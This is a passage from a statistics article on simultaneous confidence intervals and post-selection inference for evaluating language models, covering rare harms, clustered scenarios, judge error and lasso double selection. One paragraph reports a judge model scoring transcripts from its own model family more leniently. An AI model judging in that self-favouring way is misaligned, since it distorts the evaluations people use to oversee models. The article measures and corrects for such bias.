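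These are worst-case bounds, so a band's coverage may be much better than they guarantee. Checking this requires calculating or simulating the coverage for scores like those in the screen.

### Coverage with 100 scenarios

The running example treats every standard error as exactly 0.1. A real evaluator estimates each one from the same 100 scenarios, and some estimates come out too small. For normal scores, the standardised error follows a t distribution with 99 degrees of freedom, which has slightly heavier tails than the normal. An ordinary interval's coverage falls only from 95% to 94.7%, but a band over 1,000 independent behaviours with the critical value 4.06 covers all the true values only about 90.5% of the time. Taking the critical value from the t distribution raises it to 4.24 and restores 95% coverage. The multiplier bootstrap does not make this correction if it standardises each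 column only once, as in the steps given earlier.

Skewed scores do more damage. Skewness, γ, is 0 for a symmetric distribution and 2 for an exponential one. If γ is positive, the chance that an estimate falls more than x estimated standard errors below the truth is roughly exp(γx³/(3√n)) times the normal value. The chance that it falls equally far above the truth is the normal value divided by about the same factor. With γ = 1 and n = 100, the factor is 1.3 at 1.96 standard errors. Fewer misses on one side nearly offset the extra misses on the other, so ordinary intervals stay close to their nominal coverage. At 4.06 standard errors the factor is about 9, the extra misses far exceed the reduction on the other side, and the band's coverage drops to roughly 80%. The power 3/2 appears in the bounds because the critical value grows like √(2 log p) and the exponent contains its cube.

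Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated the largest error among 400 or 800 averages, aiming for 90% coverage. They did not divide by estimated standard errors, so the results do not include the t effect. In one design with n = 100, each score was the difference between two independent draws from the same distribution, much like a paired comparison of two identical models. Coverage ranged from 90.7% to 93.8% with normal multipliers and from 88.7% to 89.7% with random signs.

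A second design used skewed scores and n = 400. With exponential scores, the most skewed, coverage fell to about 84–86% with normal multipliers and 81–84% with random signs. Resampling whole rows with replacement, which preserves the data's skewness, gave about 92%. *High-dimensional bootstrap and asymptotic expansion* (2024) likewise notes that bootstraps that match the skewness tend to beat the normal approximation in numerical experiments.

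These results favour comparisons between models over estimates for a single model. If a behaviour did not change, the paired differences are usually symmetric around zero, even when each model's own scores are heavily skewed.

Symmetry also makes an exact test possible. If two models behave identically, swapping their labels in any scenario does not change the distribution of the data. An evaluator can therefore reverse the signs of randomly chosen rows, recompute the largest standardised difference, and repeat this many times. If the evaluator declares a change only when the observed maximum is among the top 5%, the false alarm rate is at most 5% for any n and p. However, this tests only the hypothesis that no behaviour changed, and does not give an interval for a behaviour that did.

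### Rare behaviours

The normal approximation fails when a behaviour never occurs in the sample. If a model does something harmful in 0 of 100 scenarios, the estimated standard error is √(0 × 1/100) = 0, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. No critical value can widen it, because any multiple of zero is zero. The bootstrap fails too, because a column of zeros stays zero whatever the random numbers are.

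A behaviour with a true rate of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 scenarios. When it doesn't appear, its ordinary interval has zero width and misses the true rate, so the interval covers that rate only about 63% of the time. In a screen of 1,000 such behaviours, about 366 intervals would fail this way. Safety tests often produce rates close to 0% or 100%. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, ran an older OpenAI model on 100 harmful requests and found nearly the same refusal behaviour on all of them.

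Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured how often single intervals cover the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 datasets of each size for each rate, and repeated the experiment five times. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. That average includes many rates near 50%, where the approximation works well, so it overstates coverage for rare harms. Intervals from resampling the questions also covered the true rate too rarely.

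An exact limit avoids the approximation. If the true rate is r, the chance of no events in 100 independent scenarios is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰. The upper end of an exact 95% interval is the rate at which that chance equals 2.5%:

r = 1 − 0.025^(1/100) = 3.6%.

A band over 1,000 behaviours replaces 0.025 with 0.025/1,000, which gives

r = 1 − 0.000025^(1/100) = 10.05%.

| Events in 100 scenarios | Upper limit, normal band for 1,000 | Upper limit, exact interval for one behaviour | Upper limit, exact band for 1,000 |
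|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.6% | 10.05% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.4% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 13.8% | 11.3% | 19.7% |

Seeing no events for any of 1,000 behaviours is therefore compatible with any one of them occurring in a tenth of scenarios. To lower the upper limit to 1% when no events occur, an evaluator needs about 370 scenarios for a single behaviour and about 1,050 for a band over 1,000 behaviours.

The exact band is proven to hold at n = 100. It requires independent scenarios but allows any dependence between behaviours. It also works for comparing two models. If none of 100 scenarios made the new model misbehave when the old one did not, the band's upper limit on the probability of such a scenario is 10.05%. The behaviour's rate cannot have risen by more than that probability.

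The normal band can fail even for behaviours that are not especially rare. Suppose each of 1,000 behaviours has a true rate of 10%. With 100 scenarios, the normal band misses the true rate whenever a behaviour occurs three times or fewer, which has a 0.78% chance of happening for each behaviour. About eight intervals would miss in an average run, instead of the intended 0.05. With 1,000 scenarios and independent behaviours, joint coverage would still be only about 85%.

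For single intervals, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, partly because exact intervals are wider than necessary. This advice does not hold for simultaneous bands. With the critical value 4.06, the Wilson interval for one event in 100 starts at about 0.055%. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.05% occurs at least once in 4.9% of 100-sample runs, and its interval then excludes the true rate. That miss rate is acceptable for a single 95% interval, but it produces about 49 misses among 1,000 such behaviours.

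The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that all rates are equally likely. After no events in 100, it runs from 0.025% to 3.6%. This range excludes zero, so it never contains the true rate of a behaviour that never occurs. The interval's coverage is correct on average if rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but the rates of rare harms are close to 0.

Another approach gives every behaviour's interval the same width instead of dividing by the standard errors. *A scale-free density bound for Gaussian maxima* (2026) shows that normal and bootstrap approximations can then remain accurate even when many behaviours have very small variances, as long as the largest variance is not too small. But the common behaviours set the width. If some occur about half the time, the band for 1,000 behaviours extends about 20 percentage points each way, so the upper limit for a behaviour never seen in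 the sample is 20% instead of 10%.

For scores on a scale, exact methods can give much wider intervals than the normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid band for any bounded score at any sample size. For differences between two scores on a scale from 1 to 10, with 100 scenarios and 1,000 behaviours, this band extends 4.1 points each way, while the normal band extends 0.41 points when the standard deviation is 1. In this example, an evaluator must either accept intervals ten times as wide or rely on the approximation.

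### Scenarios that come in groups

The bounds and exact limits above assume independent scenarios. Evaluators often write scenarios in groups, such as several questions about one text or several versions of one plot. A model that misreads the text may then fail all its questions together. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) introduced evaluators of language models to *clustered standard errors*, a method from the social sciences. It adds the products of deviations within each group to the usual variance:

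SE² = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) Σ over groups Σ over pairs i ≠ j in the group (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ is the overall average, and each pair counts in both orders. The extra term plays the role that the correlation ρ played in the earlier calculation for two sessions per scenario, but it works for groups of any size.

Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. The last two columns below show what would happen if the ordinary standard errors were too small by the same ratio throughout a screen.

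| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Coverage of an ordinary 95% interval | Average misses in a band of 1,000 (intended: 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 92.5% | 0.23 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 70% | 31 |
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 48% | 184 |

Bands are much more sensitive to this mistake than ordinary intervals. When the standard errors are too small by a factor of 1.10, the coverage of an ordinary 95% interval falls to 92.5%, while the coverage of a 95% band over 1,000 independent behaviours falls to about 80%. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, supports clustered and paired comparisons, so the adjustment takes little effort once the evaluator has recorded the groups.

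Clustered standard errors need many groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on them also missed the true value too often when samples were small. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage across sample sizes. If the 100 scenarios in the running example were ten variations on each of ten plots, the band would have to use the ten plot averages as its rows. Even if those averages were exactly normal, the critical value for 1,000 behaviours would be above 7.

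Running the same scenarios repeatedly reduces error only up to a point. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, answering each question twice reduces the variance of the average by a third, and answering it four times reduces it by half. Even unlimited answers cannot reduce it by more than two thirds, because the choice of questions remains a source of error.

### Heavy-tailed scores

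Outliers can also invalidate the band. The m-th *moment* of a distribution is the average of |x|ᵐ, which is infinite in a heavy-tailed distribution once m is large enough. Kock and Preinerstorfer (2023), in *A remark on moment-dependent phase transitions in high-dimensional Gaussian approximations*, showed that with m finite moments, normal critical values work when p grows more slowly than n^(m/2 − 1). When p grows faster, the chance of at least one miss approaches 100% for some distributions.

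Since 1,000 is 100^1.5, a screen in which p kept growing as n^1.5 would need at least five finite moments. With four finite moments, the boundary is p = n. These conditions describe growth, so an evaluator cannot use them to judge whether a particular screen with 100 scenarios is safe. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for high dimensional Central Limit Theorem* (2025) studies the theorem's moment conditions more generally.

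Judge scores on a fixed scale have finite moments of every order, and *Optimal central limit theorem for bounded random variables in high dimensions* (2026) covers such bounded scores. Response lengths, tool-call counts and agent spending may have heavy tails. Bounded scores can cause similar problems in a small sample. If a model scores 1 in 99% of sessions and 10 in the rest, the standard deviation is 0.9, and a bad session is about ten standard deviations from the mean. The constant B is then about 10 instead of 1, which makes the 2020 bound ten times larger.

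*Robust High-dimensional Tuning Free Multiple Testing* (2022) builds simultaneous intervals that are robust to outliers. For each behaviour, it averages the scores in every pair of observations and takes the median of those averages. This works well for symmetric scores with occasional extreme values, but poorly when the outliers are the harm the evaluator wants to measure. In the example above, only about 2% of pairs include a bad session, so the median is 1 and the bad sessions don't affect the estimate.

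### Errors made by the judge

If the judge model misinterprets a session, it may score 20 metrics incorrectly at once. The errors are then correlated across behaviours, but the scenarios are still independent, so this correlation does not invalidate the multiplier bootstrap or Bonferroni's band.

A judge may also score the same response differently on different calls. Kher and colleagues point out that an estimated rate then describes the whole evaluation pipeline, not the tested model alone. If the evaluator samples scenarios and calls the judge separately for each session, the spread between scenarios already includes this noise. Other designs leave this noise out. In *Scoring What Matters*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) reuse the judge's first score for each response and state that their standard errors exclude variation between repeated calls.

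Neither the bootstrap nor a larger critical value corrects a consistent bias in the judge. The bias cancels in the difference if the judge is equally lenient towards both models, but not if it favours one, for instance because it recognises the writing style of its own family. Anthropic measured a leniency of 0.1 points out of 10 in Mythos 5.1 towards transcripts attributed to another Claude, which is one standard error in the running example. A bias of that size in the difference reduces the coverage of an ordinary interval to 83%. If it affects all 1,000 behaviours, the band covers all the true effects in only about a third of runs.

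More scenarios make this worse, because the intervals shrink around the wrong value. With 400 scenarios, coverage of the ordinary interval falls to 48%, and about 20 of the band's 1,000 intervals miss. With 900 scenarios, coverage falls to 15%, and about 146 of the band's intervals miss.

The evaluator can estimate the bias by having people score some of the same sessions. If the gap between human and judge scores has a standard deviation of 1 point, estimating its average to within 0.05 points takes about 1,540 sessions for one behaviour. Exact limits for rare events need the same check, because they apply to the events the judge flags. If the judge misses half of the real cases, finding none in 100 scenarios limits the true rate to about 20%, not 10%.

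## What changes when a lasso does the selecting

Many screens use a lasso, rather than a threshold or a person, to select which results get reported. If the lasso only selects among averages, the simultaneous band already accounts for the selection. But if it selects the variables in a regression, the remaining coefficients change meaning, and ordinary intervals around them can be centred on the wrong value. Widening those intervals is a poor fix because it doesn't move their centres, so the coefficients have to be estimated differently.

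### When the lasso only chooses averages

Suppose the evaluator in the running example applies a lasso to the 1,000 estimated effects θ̂ᵢ, choosing the numbers bᵢ that minimise

Σ (θ̂ᵢ − bᵢ)² + λ Σ |bᵢ|.

The solution sets bᵢ to zero if θ̂ᵢ is within λ/2 of zero, and otherwise sets it to θ̂ᵢ moved towards zero by λ/2. With λ = 0.392, the lasso keeps exactly the behaviours that pass the 1.96 rule. A simultaneous band holds for any subset of behaviours, however chosen, so the band with critical value 4.06 covers the true effects of whichever behaviours the lasso keeps.

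The band's guarantee holds only if the evaluator centres the band on the original estimates rather than the lasso's shrunken ones. The lasso shrinks an estimate of 0.25, for example, to 0.054. If a true effect is large, an interval of the band's width misses it 1.8% of the time when centred on the shrunken estimate, compared with 0.005% when centred on the original.

The same reasoning applies to HypotheSAEs when the analyst uses the lasso to choose features and then reports separation scores. Each score is a difference between two averages, so a band over all M features remains valid for the chosen ones. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2013) point out in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* that a lasso tends to keep one variable from a correlated group. A feature's absence from the lasso's selection is therefore weak evidence that it is unrelated to the outcome.

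### Two meanings of a coefficient

Regression coefficients are harder because each one depends on the company it keeps. Suppose an evaluator scores the harmfulness of a model's responses and regresses the score on two features of the prompt: fictional framing (x₁) and a request for detailed steps (x₂). Both have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is ρ. The *full-model coefficient* of fictional framing, β₁, is the change in the score when x₁ rises by one unit and x₂ stays fixed. If the regression leaves out x₂, the coefficient of x₁ becomes

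β₁ + ρβ₂,

because fictional framing now stands in for some of the requests for detail that accompany it. This is a *submodel coefficient*. The two can even have opposite signs. If β₁ is −0.1, β₂ is 0.3 and ρ is 0.8, the submodel coefficient is +0.14.

Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013) argue in *Valid Post-Selection Inference* that the submodel coefficient is often the right target. In their view, the full model is just the list of available variables, and a variable the analyst dropped has no coefficient, rather than a coefficient of zero. With p variables, each one appears in 2^(p−1) submodels, so there are up to p × 2^(p−1) different coefficients, or about 10.5 million for 20 variables.

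The right target depends on how the evaluator will use the result. The submodel coefficients describe what a filter does if it uses only five features of each prompt. The evaluator needs the full-model coefficient to find out whether fictional framing raises harmfulness when everything else about the prompt stays the same.

### What dropping a correlated variable does

In an example with 100 prompts, an evaluator wants to estimate β₁, the coefficient on x₁. The features x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.8, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator fits both features, drops x₂ if its estimated coefficient is within 1.96 standard errors of zero, then refits the regression and reports an ordinary interval for β₁. A lasso drops variables by a different rule, but the consequences are similar.

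With both features in the regression, the standard error for x₁ is 0.167. Dropping x₂ reduces it to 0.1, so the interval looks more precise, but its centre shifts by 0.8β₂. The table shows how often the interval covers β₁.

| β₂, in its own standard errors | Chance of dropping x₂ | Coverage of β₁ when x₂ is dropped | Coverage of β₁ overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 1 | 83% | 73% | 76% |
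| 2 | 48% | 24% | 61% |
| 3 | 15% | 2% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 95% |

Coverage falls most when x₂ has a real effect that is too small to detect reliably, and it falls further as the correlation rises. At ρ = 0.95, a coefficient of one standard error on x₂ reduces overall coverage of β₁ to about 26%.

When the target is the submodel coefficient, meaning the coefficient in the model that was fitted, the same intervals cover it between 93% and 97% of the time in every row of the table. *On Various Confidence Intervals Post-Model-Selection* (2014) likewise found only moderate departures from nominal coverage for a target that depends on the chosen model, and contrasted this with earlier work on covering the true parameter. The example is lenient, though, because the evaluator reports x₁ whatever its estimate. If x₁ also had to pass a significance filter, that would reduce coverage further.

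### Why a larger sample does not settle the matter

If β₂ stays fixed while the number of prompts grows, its estimate eventually lies many standard errors from zero. The evaluator then always keeps x₂, and coverage returns to 95%. Some selection rules are *consistent*, which means that the chance of choosing exactly the right variables tends to 100%. In *Model Selection and Inference*, Leeb and Pötscher (2005) call it a myth that selection by such a rule does no harm in large samples.

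But for every sample size there is another small value of β₂ that reduces coverage. The Bayesian information criterion, a popular consistent rule, keeps x₂ only if its estimate exceeds √(log n) standard errors. In the example above, the lowest coverage over all values of β₂ under this rule is about 55% with 100 prompts, 31% with 10,000 and 17% with a million. The cut-off rises with n, so the rule can discard larger effects, measured in standard errors.

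Estimators that set small coefficients to zero share this weakness. Some have the *oracle property*: for any fixed coefficients, they eventually perform as well as if the zero coefficients were known in advance. *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator* (2007) compares them to a classic counterexample by the statistician Joseph Hodges, an estimator that looks unbeatable at any fixed value but behaves badly close to zero. Their error distribution can "escape to infinity" as small coefficients shrink with the sample size, even though the limit for any fixed coefficient is well behaved. *On Hodges' Superefficiency and Merits of Oracle Property in Model Selection* (2016) shows for a Hodges-type procedure that the erratic behaviour also occurs when just one of many coefficients is near its critical value.

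Building an interval from the refitted coefficient's true distribution, which selection distorts, requires estimating that distribution. Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Can One Estimate The Unconditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?*, proved that no estimator of it is uniformly consistent. At every sample size, any estimator is wrong by more than a fixed amount with substantial probability for some values of the true coefficients. A bootstrap that repeats the selection and refitting on each resample is therefore not a general solution. *Can one estimate the conditional distribution of post-model-selection estimators?* extends the result to the distribution given the selected model.

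These results limit what anyone can learn about the select-and-refit estimator, but they don't rule out wider intervals, intervals for the submodel coefficient, or other estimators.

### Covering every submodel

Berk and colleagues extend the simultaneous band to every coefficient in every submodel. For variable j in submodel M, let t(j, M) be the estimate's error divided by its standard error. Their critical value K is the 95% quantile of the largest |t(j, M)| over all submodels and all variables in them. The largest |t(j, M)| in the selected model cannot exceed this overall maximum, so the model's intervals all cover their targets at once with at least 95% probability. This is true whether the analyst uses a lasso, changes the penalty after seeing the results, or picks the model by eye, and it doesn't require any submodel to be correct.

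An analyst who searches all the submodels for the most significant coefficient, and reports that one, does need the protection of the full K.

K depends on how the variables are correlated. If they are uncorrelated, dropping one does not change the others' coefficients, and K grows like √(2 log p). In the worst case, it grows like √p. For 20 variables and known noise, K is between 3.02 and 5.60. Berk and colleagues could compute K for up to about 20 variables, and Zrnic and Jordan (2022), in *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability*, describe the approach as computationally infeasible in high dimensions.

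Limiting the size of the submodels makes the simultaneous intervals narrower. Bachoc, Blanchard and Neuvial (2018), in *On the Post Selection Inference constant under Restricted Isometry Properties*, show that when each submodel uses at most s of the p variables, the largest standardised error averages at most √(2s log(6p/s)). The bound falls towards √(2 log 2p) if every small group of variables is nearly uncorrelated. With 1,000 features and submodels of up to five, there are about 41 trillion coefficients, and Bonferroni's critical value for all of them is about 8.0, about twice the 4.06 needed for 1,000 averages.

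When features outnumber prompts, the full model leaves no residuals for estimating the noise, so the analyst also needs a noise estimate from outside the regression. Berk and colleagues suggest exact replications as one source. An evaluator of language models can get these by running the same prompts several times.

### Conditioning on the lasso's choice

Lee and colleagues make use of the fact that the analyst used a lasso and nothing else. They seek conditional coverage of the submodel coefficients, given the variables the lasso selected. The method works as follows:

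1. For fixed features and a fixed penalty λ, the lasso selects a particular set of variables with particular signs exactly when the outcomes y satisfy a list of linear inequalities, Ay ≤ b.
2. The refitted coefficient is a weighted sum of the outcomes, η′y. The analyst splits y into this sum and a remainder that is independent of it.
3. With the remainder held at its observed value, the inequalities reduce to two limits, V⁻ ≤ η′y ≤ V⁺.
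4. The coefficient therefore has a truncated normal distribution, and the analyst builds the interval from it as for a behaviour that passed the 1.96 rule.

As before, the interval is almost the ordinary one if η′y is far from both limits. It becomes very wide if η′y is close to a limit, as it is when the variable barely entered the model.

Conditioning on the signs reduces precision. The analyst can instead condition on the selected variables alone, but must then work out the limits for all 2^m sign patterns of the m variables selected. In a simulation with 25 observations, 50 variables and five real effects, Lee and colleagues found practically no difference between the two versions when the effects were strong. When the effects were weak, conditioning on the signs gave some extremely wide intervals. Fixing the signs leaves a single range with at least one finite limit, and Kivaranovic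 and Leeb showed that the expected interval length is then infinite.

On a standard diabetes dataset, the lasso selected body mass index, blood pressure and two blood measurements. For the strong effects, the conditional intervals were nearly as short as the ordinary ones. The intervals were about 1.41 times as wide with data splitting and 1.36 times as wide with the method of Berk and colleagues. One blood measurement was significant with the ordinary interval but with none of the three corrected ones.

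The derivation assumes normal errors with known variance, so it does not directly fit a binary outcome such as whether a response was harmful. *Post-selection inference for L1-penalized likelihood models* (2016) extends the approach to penalised likelihood models such as logistic regression. Conditioning on one lasso run is also not enough if the evaluator tries several penalties and keeps the most interesting list.

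### An estimating equation that tolerates mistakes

Neither approach covers the full-model coefficient. Belloni and colleagues cover it by changing the estimator so that mistakes in selecting the other variables hardly affect the estimate.

Return to the two features, writing D for the one of interest and X for the other:

Y = θD + βX + ε.

Here θ is the target. The coefficient β is a *nuisance parameter*, a quantity that the analyst must estimate along the way but does not otherwise need. Least squares finds θ from an *estimating equation*, which requires the average of (Y − θD − bX)D to be zero, where b is the analyst's estimate of β. At the true θ, the expected value of this expression is

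(β − b)ρ.

Any error in b therefore carries over to the estimate of θ. If the lasso drops X, b is 0 and the error is all of β.

Now replace the final D with D − gX, where g estimates γ, the slope in a regression of D on X. At the true θ, the expected value becomes

(β − b)(γ − g).

The error is now the product of two errors, (β − b)(γ − g). Its derivative with respect to b is −(γ − g), which is zero when g is correct, and its derivative with respect to g is −(β − b), which is zero when b is correct. Small mistakes in either nuisance parameter therefore have no first-order effect on the target. This property is called *Neyman orthogonality*, after Jerzy Neyman, who used it in statistical tests in the 1950s.

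In the earlier example, an effect on x₂ of two standard errors is 0.333, and dropping x₂ biases the ordinary estimate by 0.267. If the analyst drops x₂ but uses the new equation with g = 0.75 when the correct slope is 0.8, the bias is about 0.042. That is a quarter of the full regression's standard error and would reduce coverage only to about 94%.

For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the response was harmful, Belloni and colleagues use logistic regression. The probability that Y = 1 is Λ(θⱼDⱼ + X′β), where Dⱼ is the feature of interest, X is the list of all other features, and Λ(t) = eᵗ/(1 + eᵗ). The orthogonal expression, or *score*, is

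ψⱼ = [Y − Λ(θⱼDⱼ + X′β)] × (Dⱼ − X′γⱼ).

Let f² be the variance of Y given the features, which is Λ(1 − Λ). The slopes γⱼ come from a regression of Dⱼ on the other features in which each prompt has weight f². Both derivatives of the expected score are zero at the true values:

- With respect to β, the derivative is −E[f²(Dⱼ − X′γⱼ)X′]. It is zero because the residuals of a weighted regression are uncorrelated, under the same weights, with the variables in it.
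- With respect to γⱼ, the derivative is −E[(Y − Λ)X′]. It is zero because, if the logistic model holds, the prediction error averages zero whatever the features are.

The usual logistic score uses Dⱼ in place of Dⱼ − X′γⱼ. Its derivative with respect to β is −E[f²DⱼX′], which is generally nonzero when the features are correlated.

### From one coefficient to a band

Belloni and colleagues then show that every estimate behaves like a plain average. Let σⱼ/√n be the standard error of θ̂ⱼ, and let Jⱼ be the derivative of the expected score with respect to θⱼ. For prompts i = 1 to n,

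√n(θ̂ⱼ − θⱼ)/σⱼ = (1/√n) Σᵢ ψ̄ᵢⱼ + Rⱼ, with ψ̄ᵢⱼ = −ψᵢⱼ/(σⱼJⱼ),

and the largest remainder |Rⱼ| over all the targets tends to zero. The proof expands the expected score around the true values. The term that is linear in the nuisance errors vanishes by orthogonality, which leaves terms in the squares of those errors.

Suppose s features capture nearly all of each relationship, and let a be the largest of the number of prompts (n), targets and controls. The lasso's nuisance errors are then of order √(s log a/n). Without orthogonality, they could bias the target estimate by about √(s log a) standard errors, however many prompts there are. Orthogonality reduces the bias to order s log a/√n standard errors, which shrinks as prompts are added. For s = 5 and 2,000 features, s log a/√n is 1.7 with 500 prompts and 0.24 with 50,000. Unknown constants multiply these figures, so they show how fast the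 bias shrinks rather than its actual size.

Once the estimates behave like averages, the multiplier bootstrap applies. The analyst computes each prompt's estimated score ψ̄ᵢⱼ for every target and bootstraps these scores to get the critical value c. Every bootstrap draw reuses the same scores, so the analyst never refits a lasso.

The main theorem is that

P(|θ̂ⱼ − θⱼ| ≤ cσ̂ⱼ/√n for every target j) → 95%,

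uniformly over all the data distributions that satisfy the assumptions, even if targets and controls each far outnumber prompts. Uniformity answers Leeb and Pötscher's objection. At a given sample size, the bound on the coverage error applies to the worst distribution in the class, including those with coefficients just too weak to detect. This doesn't contradict their impossibility results, because the new estimator never sets its target to zero, and its distribution hardly depends on which other variables the lasso happened to keep.

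The theorem also covers outcomes measured on a scale, such as a harm score. The analyst can turn the score into a yes-or-no outcome at each possible cut-off, and the band then holds for all features and cut-offs together.

### What the theorem assumes

In plain words, the assumptions for the logistic band are these:

- **Independent prompts.** The band for averages needs the same condition.
- **A nearly correct model.** The logistic formula with all the features must give the probability of a harmful response up to a small error.
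- **Approximate sparsity, twice.** A few features must capture nearly all of the relationship with the outcome. For each target, a few other features must also capture nearly all of its relationship with the rest.
- **No near-duplicates.** No feature may be almost a combination of others. If two features are active on the same prompts, the data cannot separate their coefficients.
- **An outcome that is neither too rare nor too common.** The variance f² must not approach zero.
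- **Limited tails.** Features and coefficients must not take extreme values too often. Features with a fixed range satisfy the first part.
- **Enough prompts.** In the simplest version of the theorem, (log a)⁷/n and s²(log a)³/n^(1 − 2/q) must both tend to zero, where q is above 4 and is larger when the features have lighter tails.

The assumption about rare outcomes seriously constrains safety work. If 1% of responses are harmful, 500 prompts yield about five harmful responses. Standard errors are then about five times as large as when half the responses are harmful, and the normal approximation is doubtful. A developer could use harder prompts to raise the rate, but the coefficients would then describe those prompts.

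With 500 prompts and 2,000 features, (log a)⁷/n is about 2,900, so at this size the theorem guarantees no more than the theorems for plain averages do.

### A recipe for harmful responses

Suppose an evaluator has a few thousand prompt features and wants a band for the association of each with a harmful response. Belloni and colleagues describe an implementation called *double selection*, which produces the orthogonality without solving the new equation directly. Adapted to this case, the steps are:

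1. Make one row per independent prompt, with Y = 1 for a harmful response. Remove near-duplicate features and those active on very few prompts. Berk and colleagues note that screening does not invalidate later inference if it ignores the outcome.
2. Fit a logistic lasso of Y on all the features. Refit the selected features without a penalty to get a predicted probability for each prompt.
3. Give each prompt the weight f̂², which is its predicted probability times one minus that probability.
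4. For each target feature, fit a weighted lasso of that feature on all the others.
5. Fit an ordinary logistic regression of Y on the target and every feature selected in step 2 or step 4. The target's coefficient is the estimate θ̂ⱼ.
6. Compute the scores and standard errors, and run the multiplier bootstrap over every feature that the evaluator could have reported.

The lasso in step 4 keeps the variables whose omission does the most harm. In the example with two features, x₂'s estimated relationship with the outcome may be only one or two standard errors from zero, so the first lasso often drops it. Its relationship with x₁ is about 13 standard errors from zero, so the second lasso will almost certainly keep it. A variable that both lassos drop must be weakly related to both the outcome and the target, so omitting it does little harm.

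The choice of penalty also matters. Many analysts use cross-validation, which tries several values and keeps the one that predicts held-out data best. *High-Dimensional Metrics in R* (2016) warns that cross-validation lacks theoretical justification in high-dimensional settings. Belloni and colleagues use a formula that sets the penalty slightly above the level that noise alone would be likely to reach. They also found in simulations that it helps to compute the standard error in two ways and use the larger.

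The evaluator can also split the sample, estimating the nuisance parameters on one part of the prompts and the target coefficients on the other. This substantially relaxes the theorem's limits on how complicated the nuisance estimates may be, because their errors are then independent of the prompts used for the targets. The evaluator can then swap the two parts and average the results so that every prompt contributes to the final estimates. Prompts written as a group must stay in the same part. Splitting works less well when only a few prompts carry the relevant information, which Zrnic and Jordan mention as a weakness of data splitting in general. With five harmful responses in total, one part could easily contain only one.

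### Coverage in simulations

Belloni and colleagues tested double selection with 500 observations and 2,000 variables. They simulated 500 datasets for each setting and used 5,000 bootstrap draws for each dataset. Before any transformation, adjacent variables had a correlation of 0.5, which halved with each further step. The variables shifted the outcome up or down in the first design and also changed its spread in the second. The coefficient for variable j either declined steadily, as 2/j², or peaked at the third and fourth variables, as 0.5/(j − 3.5)². No coefficient was exactly zero, but nearly all were tiny.

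The naive method used for comparison refits the variables chosen by the lasso as if they had been fixed in advance. For single 95% intervals on the first five coefficients, double selection missed the true value between 3.4% and 9.2% of the time across all settings, while the naive method's miss rate ranged from 3.0% to 97.2%. The naive rate also varied within one setting. In the first design with peaked coefficients, it was 3.0% for the second coefficient and 88.6% for the fourth.

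The next table gives the share of simultaneous bands that missed at least one true coefficient, at a single cut-off of the outcome. This share should be 5%.

| Design and coefficients | Double selection, 10 targets | Naive, 10 targets | Double selection, 1,000 targets | Naive, 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift, declining | 3.6% | 13.6% | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| Shift, peaked | 3.6% | 80.2% | 14.2% | 40.4% |
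| Shift and spread, declining | 3.8% | 4.0% | 6.2% | 4.8% |
| Shift and spread, peaked | 9.0% | 94.6% | 8.4% | 36.2% |

With 1,000 targets, twice the number of observations, the double-selection band covered all the true coefficients between 86% and 96% of the time. With 500 datasets, the sampling error in a miss rate near 5% is about one percentage point, so sampling error cannot explain the highest miss rate, 14.2%. The naive method did well for some patterns of coefficients, but an evaluator cannot tell beforehand which pattern the coefficients follow.

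A larger critical value did not fix the naive method. With ten targets and peaked coefficients, its miss rates were still 80.2% and 94.6% after the switch from the bootstrap to Bonferroni, because the intervals were in the wrong place.

Belloni and colleagues also computed bands that had to hold over a range of cut-offs. Double selection was less reliable for these bands, missing between 3.2% and 40.8% of the time. Across all 16 combinations of setting and target, its miss rate was within a factor of three of the intended 5% in 13, compared with seven for the naive method with a bootstrap critical value. An evaluator with a few hundred prompts would do better to fix one definition of a harmful response in advance than to seek a band over every possible cut-off.

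### Software

The free R package hdm implements double selection and the bootstrap band. *Valid Simultaneous Inference in High-Dimensional Settings (with the hdm package for R)* (Bach, Chernozhukov and Spindler, 2018) explains how to use it for linear regression. The function `rlassoEffects()` estimates the target coefficients, which the analyst lists in its `index` argument, and `confint()` with `joint=TRUE` returns the simultaneous band. With a yes-or-no outcome, linear regression estimates changes in the probability of a harmful response. These are easier to interpret than logistic coefficients, but the regression can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1.

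Bach and colleagues also ran a simulation that separates the two problems a lasso creates. It had 60 coefficients, 12 of them nonzero, and strongly correlated variables. They used double selection throughout, so omitted variables were no longer the main concern, and varied only the correction for multiplicity. Testing each coefficient at the 5% level without a correction gave at least one false alarm in 92% of datasets with 200 observations and in 90% with 500. Bonferroni's correction reduced these rates to 6.7% and 5.0%, and a stepwise version of the bootstrap test reduced them to 8.0% and 6.2%.

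With 200 observations, the correction reduced the average number of the 12 real effects detected from 10.2 to 7.2. With 500 observations, the average fell only from 11.8 to 10.4. This was an easier test than a screen of prompt features because observations outnumbered coefficients.

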